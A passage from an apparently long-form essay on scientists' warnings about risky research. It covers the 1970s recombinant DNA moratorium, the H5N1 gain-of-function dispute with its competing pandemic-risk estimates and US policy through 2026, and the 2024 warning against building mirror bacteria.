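The board had seven members, among them a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had experience in biological research, according to Cambridge Day, and they ran their inquiry like a jury. They visited laboratories and watched Baltimore debate the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25. They unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council made nearly all the board's recommendations law, and even Vellucci voted in favour.

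In the inquiry, seven residents listened for several months and reached almost the same answer as the specialists. This is good evidence against the fear that laypeople would ban whatever they did not understand. The inquiry delayed some research in one city, but it also gave the rules public consent, which Asilomar could not provide.

Scientists saw Congress as a greater threat. By 1978 its members had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which became law. One would have punished violations of the guidelines with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. Another, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have given the power to license laboratories to a commission made up mostly of nonscientists. Berg told a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and he spent much of his time opposing such bills.

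### Why the fear receded

Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had lived in culture since the 1920s and was poorly suited to the human gut. Anderson and a colleague had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but most participants had too little time, or too little training in infectious disease, to absorb it. In 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 being turned into an epidemic germ.

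In the same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make them produce anything harmful. This reasoning did not apply to bacterial toxin genes, which have no such interruptions.

In the most direct test, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into plasmids in weakened *E. coli*. They reported in 1979 that mice that swallowed the living bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected.

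Researchers had also gained experience by February 1978, when Berg drafted a revision of his letter noting that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". But that record could not rule out a rare disaster, or a cancer that takes decades to develop. If each study had a chance q of causing noticeable harm, the chance that 250 studies would cause none is (1 − q)²⁵⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 1.2%. The biology of K-12 and of animal genes was a better reason for relaxing the rules.

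NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Berg never published his revision, because Kennedy had withdrawn support for his own bill and the political threat had faded. He should have published it anyway, because the signatories had announced their fear at a press conference and the public deserved to hear from them that they were now less afraid.

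### The patent application

Yi uses letters and memoranda from Stanford to complicate the moratorium supporters' usual account of it as a sacrifice by scientists who put safety first. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed the licensing of inventions at Stanford, read the story and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen filed an internal disclosure on 24 June, a month before *Science* printed the letter that he and Boyer had signed. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the moratorium.

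Berg had expressed reservations about patenting academic work. In January 1975 Morrow wrote to him about the patent application, which did not list Morrow as an inventor. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported that Stanford biochemists were worried about how it would look to seek a patent while advising others to "go slow". According to the historian Matthew Cobb, whom Yi cites, Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Most participants at the conference did not know about the application, but Robert Helling, who was also not listed as an inventor, asked Cohen about it there, and Cohen refused to discuss it.

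None of this shows that anyone invented the danger for profit. Pollack had raised his objection three years before the patent application, and the moratorium applied to Cohen and Boyer too. Cohen told Stanford's lawyer that he would not gain personally. But participants should have been told that two signatories had a patent pending on the technique, because they were judging how far to trust one another's advice. Once the application became widely known, it damaged Cohen's standing with colleagues, probably more than an early announcement would have.

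The prospect of money also made the rules harder to keep. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the resulting bacteria after learning of the breach, and only later destroyed them. A writer who spent months in Boyer's laboratory found that not knowing the NIH rules seemed "almost chic" among its young scientists. Voluntary restraint had held for seven months in 1974 and 1975, when few people expected to get rich, but it was less reliable two years later.

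### Fifty years of verdicts

Watson soon regretted signing the letter. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and in 1977 he dismissed the whole affair as "hopelessly overblown". When the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg on television in March 1977 whether he had any regrets, Berg said the decision had been right at the time, but he could not say whether he would make it again.

By 1995 Berg had become prouder of it. He and Singer wrote that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident, and that most now needed no regulation. They believed early openness had won enough trust for the government to accept flexible guidelines instead of restrictive national laws. Baltimore agrees that things would have been "a lot worse" without that openness. They may be right about national law, since all the bills failed. But the publicity also helped prompt the bills,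 and no one can say how Congress would have reacted if outsiders had raised the alarm first.

Other critics object to who held the power. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained that the conference considered only the experiments its participants wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses. The historian Susan Wright and others have argued that treating the issue as a technical question of laboratory safety kept control with scientists. The record largely supports them. Berg chose the guests, the organisers chose the topics, and an NIH committee adopted the results within a day. But the rules scientists set for themselves were, at least at first, stricter than the danger turned out to require.

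People proposing later research pauses, in virology and in the 2023 open letter on artificial intelligence, have looked back to Asilomar. In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and others held a fiftieth-anniversary meeting there, and this time the programme included biological weapons. Campos told Distillations that people should recover the feeling of a moment when the science "was not yet settled".

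### A false alarm, and what it cost

Judged by its outcome, the warning was a false alarm. The preparedness paradox, which makes the year 2000 bug hard to assess, mostly doesn't apply here. NIH relaxed the precautions after 1978 while the number of experiments grew enormously, and no epidemic followed. The rules therefore cannot explain the safety of the ordinary experiments done without them. For the few kinds of work still strictly controlled, such as copying genes for deadly toxins, the good safety record is weaker evidence that the danger was small.

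In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace (2015) found that scientists still disagree about whether the warning was reasonable given what their predecessors could have known in 1974. Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. If a laboratory released a civilisation-ending organism about once a month, halving the escape rate would delay the catastrophe by only about a month.

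The threshold rule can take account of this. Let C be the cost of the pause and the rules, L the harm from an outbreak, and k the fraction of that harm the precautions would prevent. A false alarm then costs C, and a true one gains kL − C, so the precautions are worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds

C/(kL)

If an outbreak would do 100 times as much harm as the precautions, and they would prevent half of that harm, they are justified when the probability of an outbreak is above 2%, or above 10% if they would prevent only a tenth. Nobody published a probability at the time, but given how little anyone understood these organisms, Berg's committee could reasonably have put it above 2%. The better criticism is that the committee consisted mainly of molecular biologists. A few weeks with specialists in gut infections before July 1974 might have lowered the estimate, with little loss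 of lead time.

The research time lost is hard to measure. The formal pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and the National Library of Medicine says it slowed progress "briefly". The rules that followed delayed research more, because strict ones lasted for nearly four years and high-containment laboratories were scarce. Yet they did not stop the most valuable early project. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, had chemists build an artificial gene that the strictest rules did not cover. Its bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978. Berg and Singer say useful products arrived later than scientists had predicted mainly because the experiments proved difficult.

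Caution put some of the most careful researchers at a disadvantage. In 1972 Mertz had molecules ready that might have produced the first genes copied in bacteria, but she destroyed them because of the possible hazard. Cohen and Boyer went ahead with plasmids that carried no tumour-virus genes, and Stanford's patent named them, but not Mertz, as the inventors.

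## Gain-of-function influenza research: warning without an agreed estimate

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. The natural form of the virus, H5N1, had killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Biologists use the term gain-of-function research for work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Critics feared that a virus modified this way could escape and start a pandemic. By 2015 critics and defenders of the research had published estimates of the probability of such a pandemic that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

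Laboratory tests had settled most of the fears about recombinant DNA within five years. But no ethical experiment could show whether a virus that spreads among ferrets would also spread among people, so scientists had to argue from accident records and assumptions.

### Two papers and a request to withhold details

According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called the experiment "stupid" and its result "very bad news". He described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He wanted health agencies to take H5N1 more seriously, not to stop the research. But many people who read his words in the press concluded that the research was the danger. He had already sent a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached the same general conclusion in a different way and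 sent his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers and recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them to a journal. The board wanted people with a legitimate need to receive the full papers, but no government had a system for deciding who qualified or for stopping recipients from passing them on.

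In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Unlike the biologists who called the 1974 moratorium, they did not share the fear that prompted their own. They defended their research as safe and important, and said they were stopping because of the "intense public debate", according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

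The board reversed itself at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It had heard new evidence that the findings could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and it judged that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone do harm. Some members had also learned that Fouchier's virus was less frightening than they had thought. It spread less readily than seasonal flu, and ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. Michael Imperiale, a board member, complained that "what Ron is saying now is not what was in the paper". Michael Osterholm, who voted against publication, wrote that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result.

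*Nature* and *Science* published the papers in full in May and June 2012. The moratorium lasted a year, until the researchers declared in January 2013 that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new rules for H5N1 research a month later.

### How a warning can become an information hazard

A scientist can create an information hazard by announcing that something is possible. An attacker who knows that H5N1 can gain this ability no longer has to worry about spending years on something impossible. Fouchier had already revealed this in Malta, so the board could only try to keep the method out of print.

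Officials can easily dismiss a vague warning that some laboratories are doing dangerous gain-of-function influenza research. A full technical account would convince them, but it would also tell an attacker how to repeat the work. Publicly describing a virus as one of the most dangerous anyone could make also tells malicious readers which one to pursue.

The threshold for warning, (F + H)/(F + B), depends heavily on what the warning contains. With the earlier values of 10 for the harm of a false alarm (F) and 50 for the benefit of a timely warning (B), the threshold is about 18% if the warning names only the new ability and its content does harm (H) of 1. The threshold rises to about 92% if the warning includes the method and H is 45. A scientist can therefore be right to publicise the danger while withholding the evidence for it.

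Withholding the evidence also prevents outsiders from checking it. It may fail anyway because of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one group can release what the others hold back, since two teams had reached similar results separately. Some scientists also thought that wild viruses might be acquiring the ability on their own, in which case health agencies needed the details more than attackers did. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that the changes in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not all in one strain.

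Warning about accidents is easier because the argument depends on how often laboratories make mistakes and how far influenza spreads, so the critics who went public in 2014 did not need to reveal any biological details.

### The public split of 2014

The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Alison Galvani of Yale first made their case in a medical journal article, *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They drew on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that judges set out after the trial of Nazi doctors. Under the code, researchers may put human lives at risk only for benefits that outweigh the danger and that no safer method could provide. The article applied this standard to everyone an escaped virus might infect. When Fouchier and Kawaoka objected, Lipsitch and Galvani replied on a public health news site with *The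 case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014).

In June and July 2014, government laboratories discovered several mistakes. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned that colleagues might have breathed in live anthrax and that a flu sample sent to another laboratory contained H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

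On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), 18 scientists and scholars including Lipsitch and Galvani, posted a statement online. They wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were occurring "on average over twice a week" in American laboratories. They argued that experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens "should be curtailed" until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits, and suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Imperiale and Osterholm, who had both reviewed the 2011 papers for the government, signed the statement.

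A rival group called Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, published its own statement that month. Its members were confident that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely under existing rules, and said such research was essential for understanding and treating disease. They also argued that its benefits often appear unexpectedly and build up over many years, so they are hard to weigh against the risks.

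The two groups disagreed about the burden of proof. The Cambridge group wanted the work to wait until an assessment had justified it, while Scientists for Science wanted it to continue unless someone could show that the rules had failed. This is a dispute about inductive risk, so more data would settle it only if they left little doubt.

The count of two incidents a week was weak evidence of danger. A post on virology.ws, a blog that defended the research, pointed out that a high-security laboratory must record even a computer crash as an incident. A better estimate would use the number of people who were infected.

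### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) published such an estimate that December in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre in Baltimore, had also signed the Cambridge statement. The two multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads out of control and by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

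For the first number they used American reports from 2004 to 2010 on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. Workers in biosafety level 3 laboratories, which are built for serious diseases that spread through the air, had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Published models put the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. The chance of a pandemic is then

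0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

at the low end and 0.12% at the high end, which Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded to 0.1%. That is one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years that a laboratory does this work.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied those rates to a population of about 7 billion and assumed that a laboratory strain might kill 1% to 60% of those it infected, which gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (They originally printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from their inputs, and the journal later ran an erratum.) Multiplying the 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected toll of about 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

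A second set of records gave a higher risk. Between 1982 and 2003, workers in NIH's own infectious disease laboratories had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. That rate implies a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. It might be too high because flu laboratories often take extra precautions and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years also included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true rate at level 3 was higher. They submitted the article to the biosecurity board as a public comment. A Scientific American article gave general readers the range of 0.01% to 0.1% and described it as preliminary.

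### Fouchier's estimate

In January 2015, Fouchier reworked the calculation for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus. He also counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, which gave 70,000 person-years without a viral infection, so he put the rate below one in 70,000. He then lowered that estimate to account for the laboratory's airtight cabinets, vaccinated staff and antiviral drugs, and also lowered the estimated chance of onward spread.

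The table shows how each side reached its result. Fouchier's column is for his ten workers together.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infections per year, from past accidents | 0.2% | 0.014% | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | No change | Divide by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | No change | Divide by 2.9 | 2.9 times |
| Drugs after any exposure | No change | Divide by 5 | 5 times |
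| Chance that an ordinary infection spreads | 5–60% | 5–60% | None |
| Vaccine and drugs make the patient less infectious | No change | Divide by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No change | Divide by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No change | Divide by 2 | 2 times |
| Result | Once in about 850 to 10,000 years | Once in 33 to 400 billion years | About 40 million times |

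Fouchier called the risk "negligible", noting that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. He gave no death toll of his own, but the toll hardly matters when the probability is so small. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, his highest estimate of the probability implies about one expected death every twenty years.

The past accident record accounts for a factor of only 14, Fouchier's precautions against infection for about 140, and his reductions in onward spread for 20,000.

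### Which assumptions hold up

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied in the same journal with *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), beginning with the accident record. If an event has not been seen in n years of observation, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly rate is below about 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15%, so the absence of viral infections barely rules out the original 0.2%. Laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain had reported viral infections, and many laboratories underreport them. People with access to a laboratory may also spend little time in it, so the figure of 70,000 person-years may overstate their experience.

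Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected that Fouchier had no data to support the factor of 10 for his equipment or the factor of 100 for quarantine. He had conceded the first point, writing that the size of the improvement was unknown and that he assumed "at least a factor of 10". They estimated from clinical studies that drugs and a well-matched vaccine would make a patient five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. The 0.2% rate also came partly from workers who were already vaccinated, so reducing it again for vaccination counted the same protection twice.

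The most serious problem is that Fouchier's precautions can all fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure, and most laboratory infections have no identified direct cause. In the CDC accidents of 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of the secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. Suppose a mistake like this infects an unprepared worker elsewhere once in 10,000 years. With the lowest chance of onward spread, 5%, halved because the virus is adapted to ferrets, this route alone would cause a pandemic once in 400,000 years. That is more than 80,000 times as often as Fouchier's highest estimate, once in 33 billion years. An estimate that low is credible only if every unlisted way for the virus to escape is even rarer.

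Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figures are also doubtful. They treated the infected worker as an ordinary member of the public, although a laboratory that vaccinates its staff and acts quickly must reduce the risk somewhat. Fouchier noted that there was no recorded laboratory release in more than a century of influenza research. The possible exception is a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 and closely resembled one from the 1950s. According to the virology.ws post, the strain probably came from a laboratory, but a vaccine trial is as likely a cause as an accident. Fouchier said nobody knows what happened. If a trial was responsible, the 1977 outbreak is weak evidence about leaks from secure laboratories, but it shows that research can start a worldwide epidemic.

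On severity, Fouchier argued that doctors miss mild cases of H5N1, so its true death rate must be far below 60%, and that viruses adapted to one animal often become milder in others. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that there was little evidence of many missed cases. None of the six ferrets that caught the new virus through the air died, but with so few animals, the true death rate in ferrets could be as high as 46%.

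The long record without a disaster cannot settle the dispute. Even if each laboratory had a 0.12% chance of causing a pandemic each year, the chance of no pandemic in 100 laboratory-years would be about 89%.

### If ferrets mislead, the benefits shrink too

Fouchier's claim that the virus was adapted to ferrets helped him argue that it was less dangerous to people, but it also weakened his case for the research's benefits. The main practical reason for the research was to show health agencies which wild viruses might soon spread among people, and ferret experiments are less useful for that if their results don't carry over well to people.

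In an example from Lipsitch and Inglesby, only a quarter of the viruses that spread among ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk of the research would then fall by a factor of four but still be high, and health agencies that relied on the findings would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four. Lipsitch and Inglesby also contrasted Fouchier's reassurances in 2015 with his description of the virus in 2011. He may have changed his mind for good scientific reasons, but he had first drawn attention to the work by stressing how dangerous the virus was, and critics could quote his earlier statements.

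Later evidence supported using ferrets to study how flu spreads among people. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe et al., 2015) analysed 240 estimates of how easily flu strains spread. Transmission among ferrets explained 66% of the variation in transmission among people across flu subtypes, though most experiments used too few animals to classify a single strain reliably. This link makes both the danger and the usefulness of the research more plausible.

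A small risk could still be worth taking. If a laboratory caused a pandemic once in 400,000 years, and the pandemic killed 17 million people, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, the expected loss would be about 42 lives per laboratory each year. Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics occur about every thirty years. If each killed a million people, the average toll would be about 33,000 a year, and research that reduced that toll by one part in 800 would offset the expected loss from one laboratory.

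Lipsitch and Inglesby would reply that the money could instead pay for safer flu research or better vaccines, so only benefits those alternatives could not provide should count. Both the research and the work that replaced it might have benefits that nobody can foresee. CDC scientists said findings from the ferret studies had led them to send teams to Cambodia, where the virus was infecting people. Nobody had shown that such decisions were better than the ones officials would have made otherwise, because no one had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance. This was the critics' strongest argument, and it does not depend on the disputed accident rates.

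### From the funding pause to the 2017 framework

In October 2014, two months before Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate appeared in print, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Officials also asked researchers who already had funding to stop such experiments voluntarily, and identified 18 NIH projects that might be affected. The timing suggests that the laboratory accidents and the public statement influenced officials more than any published estimate did.

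NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to make the assessment both sides had called for. The company's report, finished in 2016 and more than a thousand pages long, mostly compared the risks of different experiments. It did not estimate the absolute probability of a pandemic, because too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The biosecurity board then advised that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra scrutiny.

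The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a special review for a narrow class of proposals. As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains, officials had to decide whether an experiment would strengthen a pathogen that was "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in people. They set no numerical limit. A reviewer who accepted Fouchier's arguments about ferrets could conclude that few experiments qualified for the review.

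The reviews took place in private, and news reports revealed in 2019 that officials had approved new flu projects by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for the government to publish its reviews before the work began. The article appeared on 22 January, as a new coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, China.

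### COVID-19 and the cost of speaking

A laboratory in Wuhan had studied bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. Some people suspected COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the debate over gain-of-function research grew more heated as politicians took up the question.

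Scientists who had warned about laboratory accidents gained a much larger audience, but many listeners now took a general warning as a claim about where COVID-19 came from and as support for one political party. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist in Massachusetts, told NBC News in 2021 that scientists had avoided calling for an investigation because they feared being associated with President Donald Trump or becoming a tool for racists. Hansen's colleagues, by contrast, had worried about overstating the evidence. In May 2021, Chan, Lipsitch and 16 others published a letter in *Science* asking investigators to take both a natural origin and a laboratory accident seriously.

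In 2014 critics had called defenders of the research complacent, but after 2020 some people blamed virologists for millions of deaths or for hiding the cause. Members of Congress questioned several virologists and in 2023 released their private messages. In these, some of them had taken a laboratory origin of Covid-19 more seriously than they did in a paper they published weeks later. The virologists said that they had changed their minds as evidence came in, as scientists should. The release of the messages gives scientists a reason not to put doubts in writing, even though they need to share such doubts to catch one another's mistakes.

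Threats against scientists were common, though nobody has counted how many were about gain-of-function research. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. The survey covered every pandemic topic, and scientists with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

The argument did little to narrow the gap between the risk estimates. Until investigators establish the origin, nobody can properly include it in the record of laboratory accidents or exclude it.

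### The rules since 2024

The White House announced broader rules in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed them to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan. More experiments would need special review than before, but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, but told Zimmer and Mueller he was disappointed that the government would not share much with the public about the research it reviewed.

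On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to replace them and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording too vague. In June, NIH announced that it would end funding for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspend the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The agencies paused 40 projects, about half of which concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Some scientists objected that the pause had reached far beyond the flu experiments that began the dispute, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

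The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Officials count an information hazard as a possible harm, so an experiment could fall under the ban because of what others would learn from its results. The ban does not apply to privately funded work or to purely computational research.

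A single independent body is to review borderline proposals for all federal agencies. The policy gave officials until mid-October to set up the body and until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspensions remain in force until both are in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, the American microbiologists' society, said the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought officials meant it to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who had called for tighter control for twelve years, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

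He has good reason to be unsure, because the policy treats research as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but gives no numerical threshold. Every applicant must now judge their own proposal, although Lipsitch and Fouchier, making a similar judgement, could not agree on the risk to within a factor of a million. Applicants must also sign a statement about their proposals, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report dangerous work.

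## Mirror bacteria: a warning before anyone could build them

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists urged the world not to create mirror bacteria, cells built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Some of the 38 had been working towards making them. Nobody yet knew how to do it, and mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away. In the case of the ferret experiments, by contrast, the altered flu viruses already existed when critics went public.

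### Why immune systems and predators might fail

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. By itself, it would grow just as an ordinary version does. But for one organism to detect, attack or digest another, their molecules usually have to fit together, and mirror molecules would not fit properly with ordinary ones.

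*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the short *Science* article that carried the warning, applied this to immune systems. An animal's first line of defence uses receptors that bind to molecules common to many bacteria, and most would bind to the mirror versions poorly or not at all. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps of the immune response, because the body makes antibodies in quantity only after it has detected an invader. Experiments support part of this argument by showing that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and that they do not reliably provoke antibodies.

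Inherited immune disorders suggest how serious a partial immune failure could be. James Smith, a co-author who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that studies the risk, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that about 30% of patients with one such disorder die before age two. The comparison is imperfect because those children face ordinary bacteria well adapted to living in people, whereas a mirror bacterium could not use many of the body's nutrients and would probably grow more slowly. It could still live on nutrients that have no handedness.

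Outside the body, viruses kill bacteria in vast numbers, but they could not reproduce in a mirror cell because the cell could not read their genes. Smith considers this practically certain. Amoebae and other predators would probably struggle to digest mirror cells. The effect on plants is less clear, because they rely more on physical barriers. It is even harder to predict how far the bacteria would spread through soil and oceans. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They thought drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat every wild animal and forest.

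### From a funded project to a warning

The danger had been in print for three decades. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recalls a 1992 warning in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Chemists had only just made the first mirror protein, and nobody followed up on the warning. Some enthusiasts saw the isolation of mirror life as a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church, who later signed the 2024 warning, and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system that left other life alone.

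In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose bold projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The NSF awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build them. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, later told the journalist Stephen Ornes that there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room".

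*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity questions that included mirror life. Esvelt grew more worried as he read. In February 2022 he explained his concern over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted.

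From late 2023, Relman, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and others asked specialists to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the NSF grant. "We’ve all done our best to shoot it down," the microbiologist Vaughn Cooper told Zimmer (2024) of the *New York Times*. "And we failed." Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells.

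Unlike Paul Berg's 1974 committee, the mirror-life group brought in the relevant specialists before going public. But its review was not fully independent. Open Philanthropy, which had pursued the question from the start, helped bring the group together, and experts who stayed unconvinced were unlikely to sign. The 38 signatures are therefore weaker evidence than 38 separate judgements would be. People with something to lose also changed their minds, which is stronger evidence. Glass, for example, concluded that his two decades of work on synthetic cells might be preparing the way for a catastrophe.

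In the second half of 2024, while the group was writing, its members briefed the White House, American defence and intelligence officials, the NSF, the National Institutes of Health, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments. They also reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. This resembled coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a problem first tell those who can fix it, then the public on an agreed schedule.

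The authors then released the *Science* article with a 299-page technical report. Officials and reporters could read the article in a few minutes, and specialists could check the report for errors.

### Why they did not keep it private

Private conversation had already persuaded Adamala to stop, so the group could have kept talking to one laboratory at a time. The technical report opens by explaining why the group went public instead. The authors accept that publicity is not always the best response to a threat, but give two reasons for it in this case.

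Well-meaning scientists were likely to build mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports. Funders in the United States, China and Germany were supporting work in the field. Chemists making mirror molecules and biologists trying to build ordinary cells from scratch knew little about each other's progress, so a researcher could bring mirror life closer without intending to. Private phone calls would not have reached all of these researchers.

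The other reason concerns deliberate misuse. A malicious group could not yet build mirror bacteria alone, because it would need many skilled scientists, a large budget and specialised supplies for years. A public warning makes scientists and suppliers less likely to help such a group unknowingly, and gives it little information it could use soon.

Church is less reassuring about the barriers, and told Harvard Magazine that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. But that work was in the journals before the warning, and so was the basic idea that mirror organisms would resist attack. The new information hazard came mainly from 38 experts lending their authority to the claim that mirror organisms would be dangerous. That hazard is small while nobody can make the cells, but it will grow as they become easier to make, and nobody can withdraw the warning.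 The case for openness therefore depends on whether governments and scientists use the time before then to set up controls.

### Objections and replies

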